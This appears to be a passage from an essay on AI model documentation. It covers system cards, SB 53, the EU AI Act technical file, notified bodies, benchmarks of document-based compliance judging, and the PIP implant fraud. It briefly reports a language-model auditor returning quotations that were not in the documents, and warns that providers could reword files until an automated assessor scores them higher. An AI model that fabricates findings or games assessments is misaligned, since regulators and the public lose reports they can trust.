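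Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a card. A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Outside experts said it contained too little information about the safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

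OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, also without a system card. The company told TechCrunch that it wouldn't publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". A month later, it added the model to ChatGPT and launched a website with safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1. The scores addressed part of the criticism but were much less detailed than a system card.

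The defence that "experimental" releases don't need a card would let a company release a model to a large public and decide for itself when the experiment is over. The argument about GPT-4.1 is more reasonable, since a model weaker than one already on the market will probably add little catastrophic risk. But readers need evidence that it is weaker, and a less capable model can still be unreliable or easy to misuse.

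System cards for recent major releases have been more punctual. OpenAI published the cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on the day of release. However, the earlier card that accompanied GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version.

### From voluntary reports to legal statements

System cards now have legal consequences. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act closer to the Californian law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and signatories use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU AI Act.

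| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the Commission has had power to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026 |
| Developers publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | A safety framework and similar model reports | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
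| Only the authority receives | Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months; reports of serious incidents | Reports of serious incidents, normally within 72 hours | The full model report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

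Under SB 53, a large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can put this information in a system card. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

The law also prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models or how it manages that risk. It bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. An honest mistake like the HealthBench error would probably fall outside the prohibition even without this exemption, because those scores aren't about catastrophic risk. Only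 California's Attorney General can seek the penalties. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

SB 53 would weaken both excuses from 2025. It defines a "frontier" model by the computing power used to train it, so a developer can't exempt a model on the grounds that it has a better one. Labeling a model experimental isn't enough either, but the law does make an exception for giving outsiders access primarily to develop or evaluate the model, and a developer could try to describe a public preview that way.

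The EU's model reports give the authority much better evidence than the public gets. Developers have to explain why they consider the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. They also provide at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can check whether a score matches what the model did. The Commission can fine developers that supply incorrect or misleading information in response to its requests. Meta refused to sign the Code, but the AI Act's duties still apply to it.

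Critics have good reasons to regard system cards as marketing. Developers choose the tests, decide which results to emphasise and publish the card alongside the product launch. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which nobody could prove false. But Astra's system card also disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and had reached the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk. The claim that Astra never exceeded its authorised target in a particular test is specific enough that an investigator with access to the records could check it.

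Legal liability could make system cards more careful without making them more informative. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that many things need to be in a system card "in case something goes wrong". A developer worried about liability for false statements may also replace precise claims with vague ones, and SB 53 requires only summaries.

An early dispute shows how outsiders can use these documents. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability "High", and the group argued that the company's safety framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously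 over long periods, and that it had no evidence that this model could. The Midas Project built its case by comparing two documents OpenAI had published, without access to the model. Outsiders would need the test results to determine whether OpenAI was right about the model's autonomy.

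## The EU AI Act technical file and the people who assess it

The EU AI Act sets the minimum contents of the technical file. The provider writes it for independent assessors and regulators, who must keep it confidential. System cards, by contrast, are public, and developers largely decide what goes into them.

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to write the technical file before putting the system on the market and to keep the file up to date. The file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

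A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, which include hiring, education, public benefits, policing and border control. Annex I lists the product laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices. The Digital Omnibus amendments of July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses to December 2027 and for regulated products to August 2028.

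No provider has had to write a file under these rules yet, so official guidance is the best available indication of what one will look like. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to the file, and one of its two worked examples is a system for deciding which employees to promote. According to a companion guide (AESIA, 2025), the system evaluates employees against a set of parameters, and its recommendation helps determine their pay in the new position. The European Commission's *Employment*, a short explanation, warns that AI used in promotion may perpetuate historical discrimination.

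### The nine headings

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical file under nine headings. In the table, the examples for headings 1, 2 and 6 come from the Spanish guides, and the others are invented.

| Heading | What the provider must describe | Example for the promotion system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | The purpose, provider and version, what the system connects to, and instructions for the deployer | It recommends whether an employee should move to a new position |
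| 2. Development | Outside models, design choices and assumptions, data, oversight, test reports, cybersecurity | Positive words in text about an employee count in the employee's favour |
| 3. Operation and limits | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable harm, the input the system needs | It is less accurate for people returning from long leave |
| 4. Performance measures | Why these measures suit this system | Why overlooking good candidates matters more than overall accuracy |
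| 5. Risk management | How the provider finds and reduces risks | Measures against repeating past discrimination |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes during the system's life | An update that makes the system faster |
| 7. Standards | The official standards applied, or a detailed account of what the provider did instead | The provider's own method of testing for bias |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy of the provider's signed statement that the system meets the Act | The statement for this version |
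| 9. Monitoring after release | How the provider will keep checking performance | A quarterly comparison of recommendations for men and women |

Annex IV calls the descriptions of training data "datasheets", so part of the file should look familiar to readers of "Datasheets for Datasets" by Gebru and colleagues. Other parts require much more than a typical model card contains. The provider must explain how the system's current version relates to earlier ones, and include test logs and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

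AESIA adds that the file should explain ambiguous data labels. A column labelled "AGE", for instance, could give a patient's age now or the age at which an illness began. If the provider removed unusual values, the file should also give the reason and include a sample of them, so that an assessor can judge whether they were really mistakes.

### Good and bad entries

The Spanish guide describes what each entry should contain but doesn't show a bad one. The weak entries below are therefore invented.

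The first entry concerns the assumptions behind the design. In AESIA's example, the promotion system looks for words such as "good", "correct" and "efficient" in text about employees and assigns them values according to how often they occur. A useful entry would list the words and their values, and state the assumption that employees described in these words deserve promotion more. An assessor could then check whether managers use the words equally often for men and women who perform equally well. An entry such as "The system uses advanced language analysis to evaluate employees objectively" would be weak because it gives the assessor nothing to check.

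The entry on data needs similar care. AESIA's guide to data governance (2025) suggests simple checks on the promotion system's records. Every employee must have a joining date and a status, anyone with a leaving date must be listed as a former employee, and nobody can leave before joining. The company runs the checks daily and produces a weekly report listing who ran them, who evaluated the results and who reviewed the report.

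Records can pass all these checks and still produce a biased system. The guide gives the example of a system trained on management promotions between 1900 and 2000, when nearly everyone promoted was a man. These data contain no errors, but the system could learn to recommend men. As with the CV-screening tool, its recommendations also depend heavily on who judges the people in the data. In the example, data scientists agree on criteria with the human resources department, then decide which past employees deserved promotion. The entry "Experts labelled a complete data set" would be weaker than one that gave the criteria, the years the data cover, the proportion of women among the employees labelled as deserving, and how often two people labelling the same case disagreed.

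For each test, AESIA wants the date, the version of the data, the version of the system, the results and the signatures of those responsible. Even with all five, an entry can mislead through its choice of measure, as the CV vendor's equal error rates did. Suppose the provider tests the system on 1,500 employees whom experts have already assessed (the numbers are invented):

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
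| Employees | 1,000 | 500 |
| Ready for promotion, according to the experts | 200 | 100 |
| Recommended by the system | 200 | 100 |
| Ready but not recommended | 30 | 30 |

A weak entry might read "Bias test passed: no difference between men and women". This is true if the test compares how often the system recommends each group, which is 20% for both. But the system overlooks 30% of the women who are ready for promotion and 15% of the men who are. AESIA lists both comparisons as possible bias measures and lets the provider choose, but the provider has to justify the choice under heading 4. An assessor should therefore read that justification together with the results. The provider should also state in the file that, with samples this small, the true gap between the shares of women and men overlooked could be anywhere from about 5 to 25 percentage points.

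AESIA's fullest example is a record of an update to the promotion system, which two large customers, an insurer and a bank, want to work faster. The provider installs new versions of some software libraries, adapts the system to process data in parallel, and changes the interface to show the processing time. The change sheet gives the date, the new version, the customers' comments and each modification. It also names the parts of the file that the provider has revised to match: the list of libraries, the instructions, the diagram of components and the testing procedures. These details, which an entry such as "Version 2.4: performance improvements" would leave out, help an assessor confirm that the file describes the system in use.

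The sample sheet's listed contents don't include test results from before and after each update, though the guide asks for them elsewhere. These results matter because a change made for speed can also alter the recommendations. An assessor could run the same employees' data through both versions and count how many recommendations differ.

### Who assesses the file

The provider itself assesses the promotion system. Under Article 43, the type of system determines who assesses it. The table summarises the rules as AESIA (2025) presented them in its guide to conformity assessment, before the July 2026 amendments.

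| System | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as employment or education | The provider (Annex VI) |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied official standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body (Annex VII) |
| AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I, Section A | Whoever assesses the product under its own law: always a notified body for lifts, but only sometimes for medical devices |

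If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body. Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that check products already on sale.

Self-assessment under Annex VI has three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical file to decide whether the AI system complies. Finally, it verifies that its development process and its monitoring after release are consistent with the file. According to AESIA, a provider that has completed these steps has passed the assessment. The provider signs the declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility.

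In the second step, a company may do no more than read its own description of its product. AESIA asks for more, telling providers to test the system where a requirement calls for it and to document how they evaluated each requirement. For the third step, it recommends qualified staff who know the system. It doesn't say there that they should have had no part in building it, although a developer is badly placed to notice an assumption the whole team shares.

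The Commission can change these rules to send more Annex III systems to notified bodies. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

In AESIA's example, the provider of the promotion system keeps the file on an internal wiki and sets up controlled access for a notified body. But under Article 43, no notified body would assess this system. The more likely outside reader is a market surveillance authority, which may request the file under Article 74 once the system is on the market. So for most Annex III systems, no independent reader will see the file before release, and possibly none will afterward.

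The provider must keep the file available for ten years after putting the system on the market. Article 18 applies the same rule to the quality management documents, any decisions by a notified body and the declaration of conformity. National law has to set out how these documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. In AESIA's example, the provider keeps a backup copy and deposits the access details with a notary for ten years.

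Article 18 lists only documents, not the model or its data sets. An authority that opens a file in its eighth year might find a signed test report for a version that nobody can run any more. A provider that wants its results to remain checkable should also keep the model and test data, as far as data-protection law allows.

Large changes require a new assessment. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider described the changes in the file at the first assessment. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. A useful entry would set limits, such as which parts of the system may change and how far accuracy for any group may fall before the provider must stop and reassess.

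### How a notified body gets access

When a notified body is involved, the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what it can examine. Points 4.3 to 4.5 contain five steps:

1. The notified body reads the technical file.
2. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
3. It may require the provider to supply more evidence or carry out more tests.
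4. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. It can get access to the model, including the relevant parameters, only if this is necessary to assess conformity and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and laws protecting intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

The same steps apply to notified bodies that assess AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I.

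This order has practical advantages. Reading takes less work than testing, and the assessor can use the file to decide which tests are worth running. The parameters may be a company's most valuable secret, and an assessor can answer most questions about the promotion system without them. To find out whether the system overlooks more women than men, for example, the assessor needs to run it on suitable cases but doesn't need to inspect its parameters.

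But under this order, a good file can also be enough. The notified body is required to run its own tests only if it finds the provider's unsatisfactory, and it judges those mainly from the file. A detailed file with false results may not prompt the further questions that a vague one probably would, so the procedure depends heavily on how well people can judge a system from its documents. Financial auditors, by contrast, generally give more weight to evidence they obtain themselves.

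Access to the data is the best early safeguard. Even without the model, an assessor of a face-recognition system could count how many pictures of women and of different ethnic groups the training data contain, compare the result with the technical file, and look for test pictures that also appear in the training data.

An assessor who can test a system only through a remote connection can't tell directly whether it is the version described in the file. Comparing a hash of the running model with one recorded in the file would help, but someone with direct access to the model has to compute the first hash. The provider could do this while the assessor watches, since Annex VII gives the notified body access to the premises where development and testing take place.

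If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate. If the training data don't meet the requirements, it must refuse and explain what is wrong with them, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the provider must report changes that could affect compliance. The notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management and may retest certified systems during these audits.

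### Missing assessors and unfinished standards

In December 2025, AESIA reported that the EU had no notified bodies or harmonised standards in place for the AI Act. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

Two of the drafts were prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18286 on quality management, according to *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025). The paper described the designation of notified bodies as gradual.

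The two gaps made each other worse for biometric systems. Without harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications, a provider can't choose self-assessment and needs a notified body. In December 2025, it would have had none to apply to. The postponement to December 2027 allows more time to solve both problems, but designating notified bodies won't by itself ensure quick decisions. In Spain, AESIA says, approval of a medical device used to take 6 to 12 months and can now take 18.

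The lack of standards also affects providers that assess themselves. Under heading 7, a provider that hasn't applied a harmonised standard must describe in detail how it met each requirement. Two companies with similar promotion systems could therefore submit files with different tests and thresholds, and a regulator would have to decide whether both were adequate.

Many files may also be shorter than the nine headings suggest. The original Act allowed small and medium-sized companies to provide the information in a simplified form. The European Commission's *Article 11*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, extends this option to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown that category but are still fairly small. The Commission has to design the form, and notified bodies must accept it.

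A small company can build a system that affects a great many people, so the company's size is a poor guide to how much evidence an assessor needs. A notified body can still demand more evidence or run tests when a provider uses the simplified form. But most Annex III systems don't involve a notified body, and for those the questions on the form could largely determine what the provider checks.

### Turning the law into checks

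Annex IV specifies what a technical file must cover but not how good the evidence has to be. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with lists of specific checks.

For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with software developers and compliance staff at a bank. They divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and wrote 488 questions about them for providers of recruitment tools. One question asks which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. The provider could answer with the instructions it gives to the language model, along with tests that remove one part of a CV at a time and measure how the score changes. These are much better evidence than a statement that the tool considers only relevant qualifications.

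Buscemi and colleagues cover high-risk systems in general. They divide their checks into controls, which examine processes and documents, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Of the 66 checks in their tables, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. Technical documentation has four controls and one test, and even that test involves compiling evidence of performance and linking it to the requirements. Several of the other tests can also be done by reading documents. For red teaming, for example, the assessor examines whether anyone does it, and could find that out from a report without attacking the system.

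An assessor who followed the list literally could therefore approve a system without running it. The researchers don't present the list as complete or binding, and they describe controls and tests as complementary. They have been applying the list with the vehicle maker Scania to an AI system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks.

Some evidence is unavailable to the provider. Many recruitment tools send CVs to another company's language model, whose data and parameters are secret. Punzi and colleagues explain that the Act entitles the tool's provider only to fairly general information about the model, and reserves the detailed account of its training and design for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The provider is still legally responsible for the finished tool, so it may have to sign a declaration of conformity knowing less about the model than the regulator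 does.

The provider may rely on the model's public documentation instead. Punzi and colleagues list the supplier's model card among the possible evidence of how a recruitment tool calculates its scores. A claim that nobody outside the supplier has checked could therefore become part of a legal file. The supplier may also update the model, which would leave the file with test results for a version no longer in use. A contract can require the supplier to share more information and give notice of updates, but a small software company has little bargaining power against a large AI developer. Where a notified body is involved, it may also be unable to examine the model's parameters as a last resort, because the provider can't hand over parameters it doesn't have.

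The closest thing to practical experience so far is Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies try out the rules with official support. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) reports that twelve high-risk systems from six sectors, including employment and biometrics, went through simulated conformity assessments. These covered documentation as well as measurements such as error rates and demographic bias. The announcement doesn't give the number of systems that would have passed or any faults found in their files.

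Simulations with volunteers also can't show how assessors will behave when a refusal would keep a product off the market. No one yet knows how often notified bodies will ask for data or run their own tests, what they will have to try before they can demand a model's parameters, or how many self-assessed files regulators will examine.

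## Judging compliance from documents alone

Providers rarely publish their technical files, so researchers studying how people assess them have had to create their own. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) used a language model to produce 120 excerpts from technical files for fictional AI systems, then asked people with legal training whether each system complied with the EU AI Act. They mainly wanted to test whether language models could assess compliance, but their results also show how far experts can agree when they have only documents.

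### Writing a file without a system

The excerpts cover eight high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and road-traffic safety. Each excerpt deals with one of five articles of the Act: those on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security.

GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model from 2025, wrote the excerpts in three steps. It first described a fictional system and its provider. It then wrote a "compliance profile", which could contain a subtle way for the system to break the article. Finally, it wrote the matching part of the technical file, with instructions to invent realistic evidence where necessary and not to disclose that it was fictional. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violations.

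One excerpt describes SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, which is supposed to warn city authorities about dangerous road conditions. According to its profile, the training data came mostly from affluent central districts. The model expanded this into several paragraphs of detail with invented figures. In this text, the data contain 3.2 million labelled incidents from 25 districts, but less than 12% of the incident reports come from outlying areas with about 35% of the road network. Predicted risk scores in these under-sampled areas are 17% lower on average.

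Three experts scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for plausibility, meaning whether a large European company might realistically hand such a document to its assessor. They also scored the probability that the system complied with the article.

| Score | Plausibility ratings | Compliance ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | 4 | 56 |
| 2 | 30 | 85 |
| 3 | 50 | 65 |
| 4 | 122 | 43 |
| 5 (very high) | 154 | 111 |
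| Total | 360 | 360 |

The median plausibility score was 4, and 77% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The experts had few if any real files to compare the excerpts with, so "plausible" means the text looked the way they expected. Some had also helped the researchers improve the prompts. Short prompts had produced obvious, unrealistic violations.

GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model, wrote pages that lawyers found credible, even though the system they described did not exist. A complete file would be harder to fake, because its test logs, version history and data descriptions have to agree, but today's models are much more capable than GPT-4.1 mini. A long, detailed file used to be some evidence that somebody had spent time on it, but auditors can no longer safely assume this.

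### How far the experts agreed

Marino and colleagues measured agreement about compliance with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The experts' alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.651. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and randomly assigned scores give about 0, so the experts disagreed about 35% as much as they would have if someone had shuffled their scores among the excerpts. The researchers call this moderate agreement, too low for strong conclusions.

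Two experts accounted for much of the disagreement. One tended to score about 0.9 points low and the other 0.6 points high. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786. Training could probably reduce such differences in strictness, but some of the disagreement comes from the law. Disagreement was greatest for the articles on data and on accuracy and security, which require data to be "sufficiently representative" and accuracy to be "appropriate" without giving figures.

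All three experts who scored the SafeRoute excerpt, for example, noticed that the data didn't represent the outlying areas, but they differed over how serious this was. Their compliance scores were 2, 3 and 3. The expert who gave it a 2 would have given a lower score if the article had set a clearer minimum.

The widest split concerned risk management in a credit-scoring system, which two experts scored 5 and the third scored 1. A score of 1 means the system very probably broke the law, so the provider's result would have depended on which expert reviewed its file. Nobody can find out who was right, because there is no system to test. The benchmark uses the median score, here 5, as its reference answer, so a language model that gave this excerpt a 1 would be four points off.

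Notified bodies might agree more closely than the six experts did, because a notified body would have technical staff and the whole file. The experts were two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student, all with some specialisation in regulation. They were told to look up any machine-learning terms they didn't know and to spend about 20 minutes on each excerpt.

A real assessor could also question the provider. Marino and colleagues interviewed six other people who work in AI compliance, and some said that a single technical document can be the main evidence in an assessment, although assessors may ask for other material as they go. One of SafeRoute's reviewers was suspicious because the excerpt gave figures for the bias but none for the effect of the corrective measures. A real assessor would ask for the missing figures. If the system did not exist, the provider would then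 have to invent more data consistent with everything it had already submitted.

The experiment didn't test whether experts can spot a false file. The researchers told the model not to create violations that consisted of lies or omissions in the documentation, so the SafeRoute excerpt discloses the system's bias. A dishonest provider would leave that paragraph out, and the experts might then have given the same system a 5.

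### Language models as assessors

Marino and colleagues gave the same excerpts to ten language models, the newest from 2025, and compared their scores with the median expert's. They used weighted kappa, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It penalises errors by the square of their size, so a score two points out counts four times as much as a score one point out.

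Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a kappa of 0.863. Its score was within one point of the median expert's on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The researchers also tested whether a model could replace one of the three experts on 60 excerpts. About 91% of the time, Gemini's score was at least as close to the other two experts' scores as the replaced expert's score was.

The weakest model, o3 mini, had a kappa of 0.624. It scored higher than the median expert on 54.2% of the excerpts and lower on only 1.7%. An assessor that overscores like this would approve systems that break the law. A harsher prompt reduced GPT-4o's average overscoring from 0.46 points to 0.13, but the average size of its errors rose from 0.56 points to 0.64.

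The best models can evidently read a file much as lawyers do, but a false file will mislead both. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could also write their documentation to score well with an automated assessor. A provider with access to the same model could keep rewording a draft until the score went up, without changing the system.

A model can also go wrong when the documents are accurate. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), researchers planted false passages in documents and asked a language model to find them. Given a large batch, the model returned a table of findings with page numbers, quotations and reasons, but the quoted passages weren't in any of the documents. The researchers point out that nothing in such a report distinguishes it from a correct one. Someone with the original documents could easily catch this error by searching for each quotation.

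*Code-as-Auditor* (2026) describes a different way to make automated assessments more dependable. A language model translates legal rules into program code, which applies them to the facts of a case. In the paper's example, the code caught a violation involving dates that a model reasoning in prose had missed. Other people can inspect the code and run it again. The result still depends on the facts supplied, which in a compliance assessment usually come from the provider.

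### From documents to more documents

Language models also help providers work out what the EU AI Act requires of them. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tested TERE4AI, an open-source tool that reads a system's documentation, but not its code, and writes a list of legal requirements for the system. The tool first proposes facts about the system and discards any whose supporting quotation isn't in the documentation. Fixed rules then determine the system's risk level. Finally, a language model (GPT-6 Astra in this study) writes the requirements, each with references to the Act.

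The researchers ran the tool on one system that ranks CVs and another that analyses medical scans. The tool read only five files in total. Of the 44 facts it looks for, it could not establish 38 for the first system and 39 for the second, but still produced 250 requirements.

Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37 requirements from 1 to 5. Each requirement got at least a 4 from a majority of the experts for correctness, and likewise for completeness. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was nevertheless slightly below zero on both. Nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, so chance alone would have produced little disagreement, and small differences in how generously the experts scored were enough to match it. For example, one expert gave every requirement a 5 for correctness, while two others mostly gave 4s. The experts therefore broadly agreed that the requirements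 were correct and complete, despite the low alpha, but their ratings can't be used to tell which requirements were better than others.

A second language model, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with the majority that all 37 were correct and complete. A program that approved everything would have done equally well, so a useful test of an automated checker has to include some bad work.

The experts disagreed more about the medical program's legal status. From its documentation, three considered it high-risk, one considered it prohibited and one couldn't tell. Two experts said the documentation alone didn't support the rule the tool had used. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the CV program named code files that none of the experts had opened. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues say the tool doesn't certify compliance. But a provider could paste its output into a technical file, and an assessor's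 language model could then approve the file without anyone having run the system.

### The argument that paperwork replaces checking

Long before language models, the accounting scholar Michael Power described this danger in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999). Writing mainly about British public services, he argued that the public expected more from audits than audits could deliver, and that audits often harmed the organisations they examined. According to a summary of his research for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research, organisations created numerical measures of performance to make themselves auditable. Value-for-money audits were supposed to examine whether policies worked, but they tended to check costs and measurable outputs instead.

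An AI provider could likewise replace the difficult question of whether a promotion system treats women fairly with the easy question of whether the file contains a signed bias report. If assessors mostly ask the easy question, providers will put their effort into the report.

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how such substitutes can become part of the law, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). US civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left much of the definition open. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, which human-resources professionals promoted as evidence of compliance. Judges then increasingly accepted these procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without examining whether they worked. Edelman called this symbolic compliance.

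The AI Act could develop in the same way, because providers and consultants are already working out what its vague terms mean, and regulators have little practice of their own to compare those interpretations with. But Power and Edelman studied other fields, and nobody yet knows how regulators will treat AI files. Based on Edelman's argument, it will be worth watching whether regulators who receive a bias report ask for evidence that the bias has fallen.

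In a recent dispute over security certification, anonymous accusers alleged in deepdelver's *Delve* (2026) that Delve, a company that sells automated compliance services, produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for them. Delve disputed the allegations and said that customers could choose their own auditors, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). IANS, a security advisory firm, recommended that Delve's customers get written confirmation that the auditors had designed and carried out their own tests, and that they treat a security control as unproven if the auditor's conclusions predated the end of testing. This is sensible advice for readers of any audit report, whether or not the allegations are true.

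*AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score*, an article in Tech Policy Press, warns that an audit may "certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation" if it begins after an institution has chosen the system's objective.

Auditors who judge compliance from documents alone have too little access to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that even running a model and examining its answers isn't enough. With access to the parameters, auditors can search for harmful inputs much more efficiently. They can also train the model further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that don't appear in its normal behaviour. An assessor who only reads documents can't do either of these things, or even run the model.

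Fraud is the simplest reason for auditors to want access to an AI system as well as its documents. A manufacturer can keep documents that describe a compliant product while making a different one, as the French breast-implant company PIP did. Notified bodies can guard against this by running tests, but only for systems that the AI Act requires them to assess.

### What documents can reveal

Casper, Ezell and colleagues also wanted auditors to have documentation, code and information about training, because some faults are much easier to find there than in a model's answers. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used a patient's predicted cost as a substitute for how much care the patient needed. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated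 Black patients' needs. An auditor who tested only how well it predicted costs would have found little wrong, but an alert reader could have seen what to investigate from a document that named cost as the target.

Documents can also help an auditor decide where to test. If SafeRoute were real, it might appear accurate when tested on data from the same central districts, but an auditor who had read the figures for the outlying areas would know to test there instead. Tests of the current version also can't show what the developer changed last month or why, but documents can record both.

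Cost is a serious objection to testing everything. Marino and colleagues cite estimates from 2021, when the Act was only a proposal, that an assessment could take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. By one estimate, this was up to 17% of the total cost of an AI project. Such costs are hardest on small companies. Standard forms can save some of the work, and *TechOps* (2025) offers templates covering a system's whole life cycle. But language models make false files easier to produce, as well as honest ones, so assessors can't use all the time they save to read more files.

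Documents also make specific people accountable. A signed test report shows who accepted the result, while an auditor who only observes that a system treats women unfairly can't tell who knew about the problem. Buscemi and colleagues likewise list accountability as a purpose of their document and process checks. A signature is most useful when signing a false statement has consequences, which requires someone to discover that the statement is false.

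In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) took a more favourable view of record-keeping than he had before. He argued that records can make a value visible and practical inside an organisation when it might otherwise remain an aspiration. For example, a company that has to report a system's error rates for women must calculate them, and someone may then object to the result. But he also argued that people who have to produce records come to treat them as plain facts about performance, even when they know how much the records leave out. This helps explain why auditing keeps expanding despite the criticism.

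Power's argument is theoretical, and the small DocML experiment only partly supports it, since the prompts led some developers to write about ethics but didn't make their model cards more accurate.

These are good reasons to require documents, but none of them shows that reading is enough. A practical compromise is to read the whole file and check part of it against the system. In an invented example, a file contains 200 testable claims, 20 of which are false. An assessor who tests 20 claims chosen at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one false one. If only one claim is false, the chance falls to 10%, so the assessor should always test the claims that matter most for safety and choose the rest of the sample at random. The provider must not know in advance which claims will be tested.

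## Breast implants, medical AI and the notified body

TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was the notified body for the French breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices. It visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017).

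TÜV Rheinland gave PIP two kinds of approval. The first, granted in October 1997 and renewed three times, covered PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting its products. The second covered the design of the implants, and was required because the EU had moved breast implants into class III, the highest risk class for medical devices. PIP submitted its design file on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland issued the certificate 19 days later. These dates come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

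The file specified a silicone gel sold as Nusil, but criminal investigators found that PIP had been using an unapproved gel since October 2002. The design certificate therefore described a product that PIP had begun replacing more than a year earlier.

*French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal* (Jeanneaud, 2013) reported that doctors eventually noticed PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. The French health-products agency inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and a court convicted its managers of fraud and aggravated deception. The scandal affected some 300,000 women worldwide.

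Ruptures may have been a poor early warning of the fraud. TÜV Rheinland told the French courts that PIP's cumulative rupture rate from 2002 to 2007 was about 0.04%, similar to other makers' rates, and that the rate rose only in late 2009. If that is right, an assessor who relied on complaints would have missed the fraud for seven years.

### Gel that PIP never bought

PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computerised purchasing records. Its employees also hid the gel, but only when they heard that an audit was coming.

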